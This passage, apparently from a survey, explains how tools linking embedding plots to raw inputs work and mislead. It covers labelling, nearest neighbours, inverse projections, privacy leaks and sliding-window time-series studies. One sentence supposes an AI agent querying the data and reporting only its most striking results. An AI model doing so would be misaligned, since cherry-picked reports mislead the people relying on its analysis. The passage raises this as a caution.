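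This works because the questions are short and easy to read. A long report would not fit in a tooltip, and staff at Facebook told Kahng and colleagues that inputs with thousands of numerical features are much harder to interpret than text. The tooltip also disappears when the cursor moves, so users have to compare inputs from memory. ActiVis reduces this problem by letting users pin an item with a click, which adds a row showing how strongly each neuron responded to it. Susan can then compare correctly and wrongly classified questions side by side.

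With thumbnails, the user doesn't have to choose which dots to inspect. The Embedding Projector can draw each image in place of its dot. In a plot of handwritten digits, the background colour of each image shows its true label, so a 4 among the 9s is visible at a glance. But only some of a large dataset fits on the screen. MNIST, a standard test dataset, has 70,000 digit images, each 28 pixels wide, and a plot 1,600 pixels square fits at most 57 × 57 = 3,249 of them without overlap. In a tight cluster, images overlap at much smaller numbers, and the user sees whichever ones the program drew last.

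### Selecting a set

A lasso returns many inputs at once, so users can look for what they have in common. Boggust and colleagues describe a researcher who further trained ready-made word embeddings to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. On the plot of the new embeddings, negative words had moved to the right. The researcher brushed that side, and the tool listed the selected words with their neighbours before and after training. The words closest to "bore" had changed from "bears" and "carry" to "dull" and "waste". More surprisingly, brushing the left side showed that the number 7 had moved towards positive adjectives, presumably because reviewers give films marks out of ten. A search then showed that 2, 3 and 4 had moved to the negative side. Without the brush, the researcher would have been unlikely to think of looking up numbers and learn this about the model.

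A lasso can select points that the projection has placed together even if they are far apart in embedding space. Emblaze therefore also has a radius selection, which picks every point within a chosen distance of a centre in embedding space. In the toy example, a radius of 2 around the black dog would select the brown dog on grass and leave out the car. However, the user has to choose the radius, and a value that suits one part of the space may be far too large or small in another.

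The Embedding Projector can also isolate a selection and rerun PCA or t-SNE on those points alone. This may reveal differences that the rest of the data had hidden, but it may just as easily produce new false clusters, because t-SNE exaggerates weak groups in small datasets too.

### Filtering a table together with the plot

Inputs often come with metadata, such as a date, a source or a price. Embedding Atlas shows a chart for each metadata column and a table of the data beside the plot, and a selection in any of them filters the others. In Ren and colleagues' example of 196,630 wine reviews, selecting the United States, France and Italy in the country chart, along with a range of scores, highlights 140,732 of them. A user can also lasso a group of dots to see how their prices and countries are distributed.

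They chose this design mainly to reduce what they call friction. Each time users have to convert a file or switch to another program, they become less likely to look at the data. A shared filter also gives counts, which are harder to misjudge than a handful of examples. But the counts for a region need to be compared with those for the whole plot. Most of the wines are American, so a region of mostly American wines may be no different from the rest of the plot.

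Metadata can also suggest the wrong explanation. An imaginary analyst in the same paper colours the dots by country, sees clusters, and supposes that wines from the same region taste alike. But the encoder received only the text of the reviews. It may have grouped the reviews because they name the grape or the region, or because one critic covers most of the Italian wines. The analyst would have to read the reviews to find out which explanation is right, and a table showing only country and price would not help.

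### Nearest neighbours in embedding space

When a user clicks a dot in the Embedding Projector, a panel lists its nearest neighbours in embedding space, with their distances, and the plot highlights them. For the black dog in the toy example, the list would be:

| Neighbour | Distance |
|---|---|
| brown dog on grass | 1.0 |
| car on grass | 6.1 |
| brown dog on a sofa | 6.7 |
| white cat on a sofa | 7.8 |
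| grey cat on a sofa | 8.6 |

The list shows that the car is a false neighbour, almost as far away as the dog on the sofa. Emblaze shows such errors on the plot by drawing lines from the selected dot to its true neighbours. Short lines mean the projection is fairly faithful at that point, and long lines mean it has scattered the neighbours.

This link addresses much of the experts' scepticism, and two of the nine whom Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed called nearest neighbours their most important tool. But a list of ten neighbours always has ten entries, however distant they are, and if the list left out the distances, readers would see the car only as the second most similar photograph. Neighbours also describe only one point at a time, which some of the experts, particularly those in industry with large datasets, found too slow for anything except producing examples to show other people.

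When a user selects many points, Emblaze merges their lists of neighbours and ranks the results. The merged list can mislead if the selected points have little in common, because it can include neighbours of only a few of them. A bar beside each entry therefore shows how many of the selected points have it as a neighbour. If all the bars are short, the selection probably includes several groups.

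### From an input back to its dot

All of these links except the shared filter start from the plot, so users can easily notice a shape first and find a reason for it afterwards. The reverse link lets users start from an input. Facebook engineers often kept their own test cases that any good model should get right, and ActiVis lets them load these. A separate panel shows each input as a small square, grouped by true class, with correctly classified inputs on the left and misclassified ones on the right. Users can also define a subset, such as all questions containing "where", and hover over it to highlight its dots on the plot.

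This makes it possible to commit to a prediction. A user who suspects that the model groups photographs by setting can select every photograph taken on grass and see whether the dots gather in one place. If they do, the user still needs to brush that place and check what else is there. The two directions answer different questions. The reverse link shows where the grass photographs went, and the lasso shows what share of a region consists of grass photographs. (DeepVATS links its plot and its time series both ways for the same reason.)

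Search is the most common form of reverse link. In WizMap, typing "dialogue" highlights every abstract that contains the word. Word search fails for photographs without captions and for texts that express the same idea in other words. It also finds only what the user thinks to search for. One of the 13 users Boggust and colleagues interviewed had found an unexpected structure just by looking at a plot, and later wrote a paper about it.

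### How tools label regions automatically

Users don't know where to start in a plot of a million unlabelled dots, so WizMap and Embedding Atlas label areas of it with keywords. The two tools choose the areas differently but score words in similar ways.

WizMap divides the plot into four equal squares, divides each of these into four, and continues until every dot has a square of its own. The program then works back up, merging small squares into larger ones and summarising each. When the user zooms in, the labels for large squares give way to those for smaller ones. To summarise a square, the program joins all its texts into one long document and scores each word $w$ by how common it is in that square and how rare elsewhere. In its simplest form, this score, known as TF-IDF, is

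$$\text{score}(w, t) = n_{w,t} \times \log\frac{T}{T_w}$$

where $n_{w,t}$ is the number of times $w$ occurs in square $t$, $T$ is the number of squares and $T_w$ is the number of squares that contain $w$. The words with the highest scores become the label. On a laptop, labelling 1.8 million texts at three levels of zoom took about 55 seconds. For images and other data without words, WizMap shows the items closest to the centroid (the mean) of the points in the square instead.

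Embedding Atlas looks for visual clusters first. Ren, Hohman and Moritz (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Clustering Embedding Projections*, explain the method:

1. The program turns the plot into a density map, an image whose pixels are brighter where there are more dots.
2. From every pixel, it climbs to the brightest neighbouring pixel until it reaches a peak. Pixels that lead to the same peak form a cluster.
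3. If a peak is very close to the border of its cluster, it probably isn't a separate hill, so the program merges the cluster with the one across the border.
4. It removes the parts of each cluster where the density is below a tenth of the peak.
5. It covers each remaining shape with rectangles, fetches the texts inside them from a database, and scores the words much as WizMap does.

The clustering takes about 55 milliseconds for a map of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, whether it has 63,000 dots or 1.28 million, because the time depends on the number of pixels. Producing the keywords takes about 36 seconds for 250 clusters in a set of 200,000 chatbot conversations.

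### What a label hides

Suppose the six photographs in the toy example have the captions from the earlier table, and a tool labels the two visual clusters using the formula above, ignoring "on" and "a". In the lower-left cluster, "grass" occurs three times and never in the other cluster, so its score is $3 \log 2 \approx 2.08$. "Dog" occurs twice but also appears in the other cluster, so its score is $2 \log 1 = 0$. The tool therefore labels the clusters "grass" and "sofa".

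A user who reads these labels will conclude that the model sorts photographs by setting, although the photographs themselves left that open. Two of the three photographs in the lower left show dogs, but "dog" could not be the label because the formula gives high scores to words that distinguish an area from others and ignores what the areas share. The label also leaves out the car. The words come from the captions, which an image model never receives.

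The areas are another source of error. WizMap's squares take no account of the data, so they can split a group or combine two, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries are sensitive to the size of the squares. Embedding Atlas avoids this by following the visible clusters. Ren and colleagues defend clustering the plot rather than the embeddings because the resulting clusters match what people see, while clusters found in embedding space would overlap on the screen and confuse them. They concede that the result "does not faithfully represent clusters in the original high-dimensional data". A false cluster therefore gets a border and a name like any other, and people can't use the label to check what they see because the program derived it from the same plot. Sparse areas, where unusual inputs are likely to be, get no label after the fourth step.

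Labels still help users decide where to look. A tool can make them less likely to mislead by showing, next to each label, the percentage of inputs that contain the word inside the region and outside it.

### Labels and searches by language models

Some newer tools use a language model to write the labels. *Topic summaries and explanations*, part of the documentation for the Python library Toponymy, demonstrates this on a collection of scientific papers. The library finds 150, 49, 14 and 4 clusters at four levels of detail and calls a language model for each of the 217 clusters. The user specifies in advance what the texts are, in this case the journal, title and abstract of academic papers.

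A language model can produce a phrase like "effects of diet on heart disease" where keyword scoring might give "patients, intake, risk". It can also recognise that texts share a subject even when they have few words in common. But a fluent name makes a cluster more convincing whether or not its texts belong together. If a cluster contains two unrelated groups, a language model may choose a broader term that covers both, and the reader won't see that the cluster is mixed. Keywords from the two groups would at least look odd together.

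Language models can also search the data. According to Apple's documentation, Embedding Atlas can run a server that lets AI agents query the data and create or change charts. For instance, an agent could count how many reviews in a region mention a grape, which is better evidence than a label based on a few examples. But it could also try dozens of queries and report only the most striking results, as a person might when selecting points with a lasso.

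### Empty areas

If a user lassos an empty part of the plot, the lookup returns nothing. Yet users may well want to know what would lie between two clusters, especially if the model's decisions change there. An inverse projection generates an input for any position in the plot. Unlike the data returned by the lookup, this input is an estimate, and usually one of many possible inputs for that position.

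Cavallo and Demiralp (2017), in *Exploring Dimensionality Reductions with Forward and Backward Projections*, show why with a tool called Praxis. It was designed for tables of meaningful numbers, such as eight development indicators for 34 countries, which it projects by PCA. In forward projection, the user changes an indicator and watches the country's dot move. If the columns of $W$ are the two principal components, a change $\Delta x$ in the data moves the dot by

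$$\Delta y = W^\top \Delta x$$

In backward projection, the user drags the dot and the program works out new values for the indicators. Infinitely many changes would move the dot to the same place, so the program chooses the smallest, which is

$$\Delta x = W\,\Delta y$$

The smallest change may produce an input far from any real case. In the toy example, dragging the black dog from (1, 1) to (1, 2) gives (1, 2, 0), but the actual photograph at that position is the car, (1, 2, 6). Praxis lets users constrain the choice. For example, a user who drags Turkey towards Italy can hold life expectancy constant and cap students' skills, and a shaded map shows which positions these constraints rule out.

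These constraints don't help with pixels or embeddings, whose individual values mean little. *UnProjection* (Espadoto, Appleby and colleagues, 2021) instead uses a neural network called NNInv. Given a dataset already projected by any method, the network learns to predict each input from its two coordinates by minimising the average error. It can then produce an input for any position in the plot, including empty ones, in less than 10 milliseconds. As the user moves the cursor from a handwritten 0 to a 6, one digit gradually turns into the other.

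The generated images are blurrier than the originals, even at the positions of real dots. This is expected because two coordinates cannot specify 784 pixels, and a network that must produce one image where many are possible does best with a compromise between them.

Espadoto and colleagues also generated an image for every pixel of a plot and asked nine classifiers whether it was a 1 or a 7. With UMAP, the classifiers disagreed about the images generated in the gap between the two digits, even though the gap was wide, which might suggest that the digits are easy to tell apart. With t-SNE, the gap was narrow and the boundary sharp. However, the classifiers may have been disagreeing about images that no one would ever write. Espadoto and colleagues describe generated points as possible hypotheses for an analyst to explore.

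Wang, Dennig and colleagues (2026) point out in *LCIP* that an inverse projection turns a flat plot into a thin, curved sheet within the space of possible inputs, so a map of a classifier's decisions shows only what happens on that sheet. They also note that the error of an inverse projection can be measured only where there are real inputs, while people want to use it in the gaps between them. Their method, LCIP, trains a second network to record in 16 numbers what the projection lost about each image. Users can adjust these numbers to pull the sheet towards a real image of their choice, for example to make a frowning dog smile.

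Li, Li and colleagues (2026) go further in *LatentGandr* and do not try to invert a whole plot. They argue that two dimensions may be enough for simple datasets such as MNIST, but that projecting the embedding spaces of modern image generators loses too much information to recover. Their tool divides the space into small neighbourhoods, runs PCA in each, and shows grids of images generated along the local components.

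A generated input may also be unlike anything the model saw in training, which is a problem if the aim is to understand that particular model. The model's response to a blurred mixture of a cat and a dog, for example, may reveal nothing about how it treats real photographs. A tool should therefore mark generated inputs clearly. It can also pass each one through the model and check whether its embedding is close to those of the surrounding dots. If it isn't, the input doesn't show what that part of the plot represents.

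### Millions of points

Drawing the dots is no longer the main difficulty. On a laptop, Embedding Atlas can redraw 4 million of them 60 times a second, and more than 10 million 25 times a second. But the view in that test had only 2.56 million pixels (1,600 by 1,600), so 4 million dots could not have had a pixel each. Dots drawn later hide earlier ones, and a small class can disappear under a large one or seem to dominate it, depending on the drawing order. Embedding Atlas deals with this by blending colours independently of drawing order and by offering contour lines that show how dense each area is, which WizMap also draws. Contours give a good overview but hide individual dots, including outliers, so both tools let users zoom in to the dots.

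Nobody can read everything a lasso returns from a plot of this size. If a region contains 40,000 texts and the panel has room for 20, the user's conclusion depends on which 20 come first. File order is the easiest to use but a poor choice, because neighbouring rows often come from the same source. Showing items near the centre of the region first makes it look more uniform than it is. Boggust and colleagues first list the items that differ most and least between two models, because their interviewees were most interested in the extremes. This order helps users find surprises but is a poor guide to what is typical.

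A random sample is the fairest default, although it can miss a minority. If a tenth of the inputs in a region are of a different kind, 20 random examples will include none of them about 12% of the time. Rare inputs are a bigger problem for tools that sample before plotting. ActiVis shows about 1,000 inputs by default, and a random sample of that size has a 90% chance of missing a fault that affects one input in 10,000. ActiVis therefore lets engineers add their own test cases to the sample.

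For the full dataset, ActiVis averages each neuron's response over a subset, which is feasible even with billions of inputs. Averages are compact, but they can hide differences within the subset, just as averaging the patches of a photograph can hide differences between them.

### When the raw data are private

The data that people most want to check often includes medical records, private messages and customers' photographs. InfoQ (2025) reports that the design of Embedding Atlas "ensures data privacy". The program can compute embeddings and run its database inside the user's browser, so the data need not go to an outside server. This protects the data from the tool's provider, but anyone looking at the plot can still read every patient's record by hovering over the points. Adding a language model can also send data outside. An example in Toponymy's documentation uses a model hosted on Microsoft's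 cloud, and a hospital that followed it would send information about its records to another company.

If the user isn't allowed to see individual inputs, the tool has to return summaries, such as counts, averages or keywords. Each of these can leak private information. Keyword scoring favours words that are common in one region and rare elsewhere, such as a patient's name. Showing the item closest to the mean of a region's points, as WizMap does for images, reveals a real input.

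If users can draw any lasso they like, averages can reveal a single patient's data. Suppose a region contains 20 patients with an average age of 50, and the average falls to 49 when the user redraws the lasso to leave out one dot. The ages add up to 1,000 before the change and 931 after it, so the missing patient is 69. Refusing to summarise small groups doesn't prevent this, because both groups are fairly large. Fixing the regions in advance or adding random noise to the results is safer.

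Another option is to run public or synthetic inputs through the same model and show those instead. The user can then see complete examples, but learns how the model treats the substitutes, which may lack the peculiarities that matter in the private data. Images generated by an inverse projection are not a safe substitute, because it is trained to reproduce the private inputs.

Each of these measures weakens the link. A summary can include only properties that someone has already recorded. In the toy example, a table of animals and settings would show three sofas in the upper right, but a user would have to see the photographs to notice that all three were taken in the same lamplight.

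## A worked example with time series

In the examples so far, each dot stood for a separate item, such as a photograph or a wine review. A long sensor recording has no separate items, so a program has to cut it into pieces before a model can turn it into dots, and how the program makes the cuts affects the plot. In *DeepVATS*, Rodriguez-Fernandez, Montalvo and colleagues (2023) describe each step of a tool that does this and try it on time series whose structure they had built themselves.

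### From signal to selection

DeepVATS slides a window along the series and copies out the values inside it at each stop. If the series has $T$ values, the window holds $w$ of them and moves $s$ steps at a time (the stride), the number of windows is

$$N = \left\lfloor \frac{T - w}{s} \right\rfloor + 1$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With $T = 1{,}000$, $w = 54$ and $s = 2$, this gives $473 + 1 = 474$ windows, and each shares 52 of its 54 values with the next. With $s = 54$ there are only 18 windows, which don't overlap at all. Eighteen dots make a poor plot, and the cuts between them might fall in the middle of an interesting event, so tools of this kind normally use overlapping windows.

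The tool then trains a masked autoencoder, a network that has to fill in values hidden from it. Training minimises the squared error on the hidden values only:

$$L = \sum_{(t,i) \in M} \left(\hat{x}_{t,i} - x_{t,i}\right)^2$$

Here $M$ is the set of hidden values, $x_{t,i}$ is the true value of variable $i$ at time $t$, and $\hat{x}_{t,i}$ is the network's estimate. This needs no labels because the true values are already in the series. The user can choose to hide isolated values, longer runs or the end of each window. Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues got their best results by hiding runs when looking for segments, isolated values for anomalies, and window ends for trends. Someone exploring an unfamiliar series wouldn't know which of these patterns to expect.

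Training uses a stride of 1. By default, the tool holds out a random 20% of the windows to check whether the network is just memorising. This is a weak check, because each held-out window shares 53 of its 54 values with the window on either side, and there is a 96% chance that at least one of those two is in the training set. When the user supplies a separate test series, the tool holds out the last 20% of the training series instead, which is a much better check.

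Once the network is trained, making the plot takes five steps:

1. For each window, the last layer of the encoder produces 128 numbers at each of the 54 positions.
2. The program averages these over the positions, which leaves one embedding of 128 numbers per window.
3. UMAP, t-SNE or PCA projects the embeddings to two dimensions.
4. The plot joins the dots of successive windows with straight lines, so that the user can follow the passage of time.
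5. When the user selects dots, the tool highlights the matching windows on a line chart of the series. Selecting part of the line chart highlights the matching dots.

The second step is the pooling described earlier, applied to time steps instead of image patches. The embedding therefore records which shapes occur in a window better than where they occur.

Because each dot covers 54 values, the highlighted stretch can be much longer than the event of interest. Ten successive dots cover $54 + 9 \times 2 = 72$ values. A single faulty reading falls within 27 windows and can move 27 dots, which makes brief anomalies easier to notice on the plot but harder to locate in the series. A sudden change in behaviour falls inside 26 or 27 windows, whose dots often form a bridge between two clusters. Users can reduce the number of dots in the bridge by choosing a shorter window.

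### How overlap draws smooth curves

Overlapping windows can produce smooth curves in such a plot even when the signal has no structure, so a smooth curve or loop is not necessarily something the network has discovered.

Let $h_t$ be the 128 numbers that the network computes at time $t$, and suppose for simplicity that they depend only on the signal close to $t$. The embedding of the window that starts at time $a$ is then the average of $h_a, \dots, h_{a+53}$. The next window starts two steps later, and the difference between the two embeddings is

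$$z_{a+2} - z_a = \frac{h_{a+54} + h_{a+55} - h_a - h_{a+1}}{54}$$

The other 52 terms cancel, so successive windows have similar embeddings whatever the signal. If the signal is pure noise and the $h_t$ are independent with variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate, the expected squared difference per coordinate is $4\sigma^2/54^2$ for successive windows. For windows that don't overlap it is $2\sigma^2/54$, which is 27 times as large.

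Between these extremes, the expected squared difference grows in proportion to the gap in time, so a window's nearest neighbours are mostly the windows just before and just after it. UMAP's network of neighbours is then much like a chain, which UMAP draws as a curve. The lines between successive dots make the curve look even more convincing. DeepVATS shows the same tendency, although the cancellation is only approximate because its network has several layers and each $h_t$ can depend on a wide stretch of the window, including its edges.

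Sharing values is not enough without the averaging. Raw windows are compared position by position, and the shared values sit in different positions, so with pure noise two raw windows that overlap are on average as far apart as two that don't. Most real signals change gradually, though, and this has much the same effect as averaging. Alexeev, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *On the clustering behavior of sliding windows*, work this out for a random walk, a series in which each value equals the previous one plus a random step. If the steps are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected squared distance between the raw windows starting at times $a$ and $b$ is

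$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x_a - x_b \rVert^2 = w\,|a - b|$$

With $w = 54$, this is 108 for windows two steps apart and 27,000 for windows 500 steps apart. Alexeev and colleagues prove that the best way to divide such windows into $k$ clusters, judged by these expected distances, is to cut time into $k$ consecutive stretches as nearly equal in length as possible. They also ran k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, on 1,000 random walks of 100 values each. When the window was a sizable fraction of the series, the clusters were often unbroken stretches of time.

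A user who brushes a visual cluster and sees one unbroken stretch of the series highlighted may therefore conclude that the system was in a distinct state during that period, even though a random walk would have given the same result. A cluster of windows from several separate stretches is better evidence of a distinct state, because overlap alone does not bring together windows that are far apart in time.

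Loops need a different explanation, but they don't require a trained network either. A window that starts at time $a$ in a sine wave of period $p$ contains the values

$$\sin\frac{2\pi(a+t)}{p} = \sin\frac{2\pi a}{p}\,\cos\frac{2\pi t}{p} + \cos\frac{2\pi a}{p}\,\sin\frac{2\pi t}{p}$$

for $t = 0, \dots, w-1$. As $a$ increases, the two factors that depend on it trace out a circle, so PCA applied to the raw windows draws a circle or an ellipse. Averaging over the window shrinks such a loop, but removes it completely only if the window covers a whole number of cycles. Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues take an elliptical path in one of their plots as a sign that the model had detected the cycles in the data. The ellipse does show that the data are cyclical, but the model may have contributed nothing to it.

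Overlapping windows also cause trouble for tools that summarise a selection by its average. *Theoretical basis for subsequence time-series clustering* (Idé, 2006) explains that the averages of clusters of sliding windows turn into "sinusoidal pseudo-patterns" under fairly general conditions. For example, Alexeev and colleagues joined 30 short artificial signals end to end, each shaped roughly like a cylinder, a bell or a funnel, and clustered all the windows of the same length as one signal. The three cluster averages were almost perfect sine waves, although none of the 30 signals looked like one. This happened because the strongest wave in the joined series had a period equal to the window length.

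Short windows can fail in another way. When Alexeev and colleagues divided 42 years of Apple's share price (on a logarithmic scale) into windows of 100 trading days and formed ten clusters, each cluster's average was nearly a flat line. The windows were grouped by price level, and the averages did not show how the price typically moved over 100 days. DeepVATS avoids both problems at the display stage by highlighting the actual windows where they occur in the series.

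### What the plots revealed

The first synthetic series, S1, lasts 28 days and has four segments, each 4 to 10 days long. Each segment is a sum of sine waves with some noise. The first and third segments have the same waves with periods shorter than a day and differ only in the strength of their daily and weekly waves. With $w = 54$ and $s = 2$, the DeepVATS plot showed three areas connected by thin bridges. Brushing one area highlighted the second segment, brushing another highlighted the fourth, and brushing the remaining one highlighted both the first and third.

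Overlap can't explain this, because the second segment separates the first and third by more than six days. Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues had trained the network on windows of varying length, and the three areas appeared at every length they tried from 36 to 72. Networks trained on a single length gave less clear plots, one of which was confusing. However, the researchers did not plot the raw windows of S1 or embeddings from an untrained network, so a simpler method might also have found the segments.

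A plot of real blood pressure readings was similarly clear. The readings came from a healthy volunteer lying on a medical table, which the experimenters tilted upright partway through. The plot had two groups of dots, one for each position of the table, with a line joining them at the moment the table tilted. Since each group comes from a single unbroken period, this is weaker evidence than the merging of the two similar segments in S1.

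The parking data are the clearest example of what the link adds. They record how full the parking spaces in one Italian square were each hour. Most dots followed an elliptical path, but a few lines cut straight across the middle. From the plot alone, a user could not have told whether these were sensor faults, roadworks or an accident of the projection. The highlighted windows at the ends of the lines contained 25 December and 1 January, when drivers parked differently from usual. Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues also found that one part of the ellipse corresponded to daytime hours, and that weekdays formed a separate group from weekends and some holidays. These groups contain windows from many weeks, so overlap alone can't explain them either.

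They also planted brief disturbances in two other synthetic series. In S2, the network trained on the whole series, including both disturbances, and they were easy to find in the plot. S4 was a stricter test because the network trained only on the first 80% of the series and the single disturbance came later. A group of dots still left the main path, and selecting it highlighted the disturbance. The network evidently did not need to see the disturbance in training to represent it differently, which is useful for monitoring new data without retraining.

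The projection failed to show trends clearly. S3 combines daily and shorter cycles with a steady rise. According to the formula used to generate it, the rise adds up to about 58 units over 20 days, while the strongest cycle has an amplitude of 6, so the trend is obvious on a line chart. In the projection, it appeared only as loops whose centres gradually shifted along a curve, and Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues had to examine the loops closely to see this.

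The tool did worse on the real series, ten years of weekly Google searches for Kohl's, an American department store chain. Searches peak before each Christmas, and the peaks generally grow from year to year. The dots seemed to follow a straight path, suggesting a trend. But when the researchers selected groups of neighbouring dots, the matching windows did not form continuous periods, and the windows containing the Christmas peaks were scattered over the plot. They concluded that the tool could not give useful insights into trends. The link to the raw data prevented a mistake, because the straight path alone would have looked like a success.

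One possible cause is how DeepVATS scales the data. It can scale each window separately, which removes differences in level between windows before the data reach the network. A trend that raises every value in a window by roughly the same amount would then largely disappear.

### TimeCluster, the forerunner

DeepVATS took much of its design from TimeCluster, a tool by researchers at Swansea University that already had sliding windows, an autoencoder, a plot with lines between successive dots and a linked line chart. In a later paper, *Concurrent time-series selections using deep learning and dimension reduction*, Ali, Borgo and Jones (2021) apply the same approach to accelerometer data from an imperial cormorant. Each window holds 60 readings along three axes, or 180 numbers, which the encoder compresses to 60. When the user moves the mouse over the projection, the program finds the nearest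 dots and highlights their windows on the line chart. The user can then pick out many of the bird's dives at once instead of scrolling through the recording to mark each one, but only if the projection has kept similar windows together, as Ali and colleagues point out. The program searches for neighbours on the flat plot, so the selection also includes dissimilar windows that the projection has placed close together.

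The two tools differ mainly in how their networks learn. TimeCluster's network compresses a complete window and learns to reproduce it from the compressed version. Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues argue that such networks tend to smooth out sharp peaks, and so lose the outliers an analyst may be looking for. The other tool hides isolated values during training, which they think forces the network to capture them.

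The comparison of DeepVATS with TimeCluster used M-Toy, an artificial series with three variables. The first two contain a pattern that occurs twice, and the third is a random walk included as a distraction. The DeepVATS plot had two long lines with no dots along them, and the windows at their ends contained the two occurrences of the pattern. TimeCluster's plot had one conspicuous irregularity, but it led to an unrelated part of the series. A third plot, made by applying MDS directly to the raw windows, had no clear irregularity, and a small concentration of dots that stood out was also unrelated to the pattern.

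This is encouraging for masking, but it is a single series, and the people reading the plots knew where the pattern was. The comparison with MDS also changes both the embeddings and the projection method. Unlike MDS, UMAP exaggerates differences between groups, so a UMAP plot of the raw windows would have been a fairer test of whether the network was needed.

Long lines off the usual path were also ambiguous. They meant unusual days in the parking plot but a pattern that occurred twice in M-Toy, and telling these apart required going back to the series.

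### A larger model in the same tool

DeepVATS normally trains a new network for each series, which takes time. Santamaria-Valenzuela and colleagues, two of whom had worked on DeepVATS, therefore replaced its network with the pretrained MOMENT models, which are far larger.

| Model | Parameters | Largest cut in loss from fine-tuning | Error on all values |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepVATS autoencoder | 0.457 million | not applicable | 0.37 |
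| MOMENT small | 38 million | 22% | 0.10–0.11 |
| MOMENT base | 113 million | 10% | 0.10 |
| MOMENT large | 346 million | 4% | 0.10 |

The cuts in loss are the best that Santamaria-Valenzuela and colleagues found after trying many settings on the Kohl's series, 72 for the small model and 18 for each of the others. They count mainly how well the models filled in hidden values. The last column gives the mean squared error over all values, hidden and visible, for windows of 17 weeks. The paper describes the autoencoder's loss as 70% higher than MOMENT's, but the figures it reports make it about three and a half times as high. (MOMENT's error is roughly 70% lower, which is probably what they meant.)

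On this second measure, the original and fine-tuned versions of each MOMENT model differed by at most about 4%. Fine-tuning hardly changed the plots, which is less surprising given this small difference than given the 22%. Santamaria-Valenzuela and colleagues did not directly compare the embeddings before and after fine-tuning, for example with the distance tables that Olah proposed, so fine-tuning may also have changed the embeddings in ways that the projection hid. They list trying other projection methods as future work.

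The plots for each series looked like this:

| Series | What it contains | Autoencoder | MOMENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | four segments, two of them alike | three areas, with the similar segments together | second segment partly separate, others mixed |
| S2 | two brief disturbances | both easy to find | both present, but at the edges of clusters or inside them |
| S3 | cycles with a rising trend | shifting loops | no clear trend |
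| M-Toy | a pattern that occurs twice | both occurrences easy to find | usually one easier to find than the other |
| Kohl's | growing Christmas peaks | peaks scattered | peaks mostly together, no clear trend |

Even where fine-tuning made a visible difference, it did not always help. With the large model, it moved both disturbances in S2 from one corner of a cluster to the middle, where they were harder to spot. With the base model, it made the two occurrences in M-Toy easier to find. Fine-tuning was also slow. For the small model, it took about 130 times as long as computing the embeddings. The researchers concluded that small models without much tuning are the practical choice for an interactive tool.

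On the Kohl's series, MOMENT had a lower loss than the autoencoder and also gave the better plot. It grouped the Christmas peaks, which the autoencoder had scattered. The large model, without fine-tuning, even separated the peaks from most of the flat periods between them. The autoencoder's plots were easier to read for S1 and S2, but the loss comparison comes from the Kohl's series, so the study doesn't show that the model with the higher loss gives the better plot.

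The loss comparison is also "not entirely fair", as Santamaria-Valenzuela and colleagues acknowledge. DeepVATS trains its autoencoder to predict only hidden values, but the loss is measured on visible values too. A lower loss doesn't guarantee a more readable plot, because a model can predict a missing value accurately from nearby values without placing windows from the same segment close together. MOMENT worked best with short patterns, and often grouped similar shapes into one cluster even when they came from different segments.

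The overlap between successive windows may also have favoured the autoencoder. MOMENT divides each window into separate patches of fixed length, starting from the first value. When the window moves by two steps, the contents of every patch change, so successive windows don't automatically share most of what the model computes. The autoencoder averages over positions, so its paths are smooth almost automatically. If people find a plot readable because successive windows stay together, their judgement may partly reflect this averaging.

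Santamaria-Valenzuela and colleagues themselves judged the plots, using a stricter standard than the earlier study. The earlier study counted three areas in S1 as a success because two of the four segments were so similar, but the later team faulted MOMENT for not separating all four. They knew which model had produced each plot, and they described what they saw without a scoring rule. Because the segments in S1 are known exactly, they could have calculated how often a window's nearest neighbours in embedding space came from the same segment. The calculation would have to exclude neighbours that share any values with the window, because overlap would inflate the score.

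## From a selected region to a tested claim

A user who brushes a region and recognises what is in it has formed a hypothesis about the model. Suppose a team trains a classifier to recognise dog breeds and other animals, and a user runs 50,000 photographs through it and makes a UMAP plot of the activations in the last layer before the output. The user lassoes a visual cluster of 800 dots, and the first few thumbnails show dogs on snow. Seven steps lead from there to a tested claim about the classifier.

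| Step | What the user does | Mistake it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Select | draws the region and saves the list of photographs | a border that moves to fit the description |
| Sample | looks at photographs drawn at random from the region | a description that fits only the first few thumbnails |
| Compare | scores photographs from outside in the same way | a description that names the wrong feature |
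| State | writes down the claim and what would refute it | a claim that changes to fit the results |
| Check | measures neighbours and distances in embedding space | a false cluster |
| Repeat | tests the claim on fresh data | a pattern peculiar to one dataset |
| Intervene | changes the input or the embedding and watches the output | a pattern that the model doesn't use |

Sampling takes minutes and intervening can take days, so it makes sense to go in this order and stop as soon as the claim fails.

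### Selecting and sampling

The user should draw the lasso around the visible shape and save the list of photographs before looking at many of them. If the user looks first and then moves the border to leave out a stray cat, the selection will fit the description because the user adjusted it. The user will also need the list later, because rerunning UMAP moves the dots.

Next, the program draws photographs at random from the 800. Suppose it draws 12 and all of them show dogs on snow. If a share $p$ of the region doesn't fit the description, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{12}$, which falls to 5% when

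$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/12} \approx 0.22$$

A screen full of matching thumbnails therefore lets the user say with 95% confidence only that at most 22% of the region, or about 177 photographs, is something else. For larger samples of $n$ matching photographs, the bound is close to $3/n$, so a bound of about 5% requires 60 photographs and a bound of 1% requires 300.

These figures assume that the description came before the sample. If the user looks at 12 photographs, notices that they all show dogs on snow, and then counts the same 12 as evidence, the score is bound to be 12 out of 12. The user should find the description with one sample and score it on another. Say that 59 photographs in a second sample of 60 show dogs on snow, and the other shows a cat on snow. The bound is then about 8%. (Somebody who tries dozens of regions will find a few that fit by luck, and a bound for a single region doesn't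 allow for this.)

Photographs the user chose to click don't count as a random sample, however many there are. The formula requires every photograph in the region to have the same chance of selection, but users click on dots that stand alone, dots that the program drew on top, and dots near others that turned out to be interesting. Neighbouring dots also tend to be similar, so 12 clicks in one corner mostly show what is in that corner. Suppose a quarter of the photographs in a region show polar bears, all near one edge. Twelve random draws would miss them about 3% of the time ($0.75^{12}$), but 12 clicks near the middle would miss them every time.

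### Comparing with photographs outside

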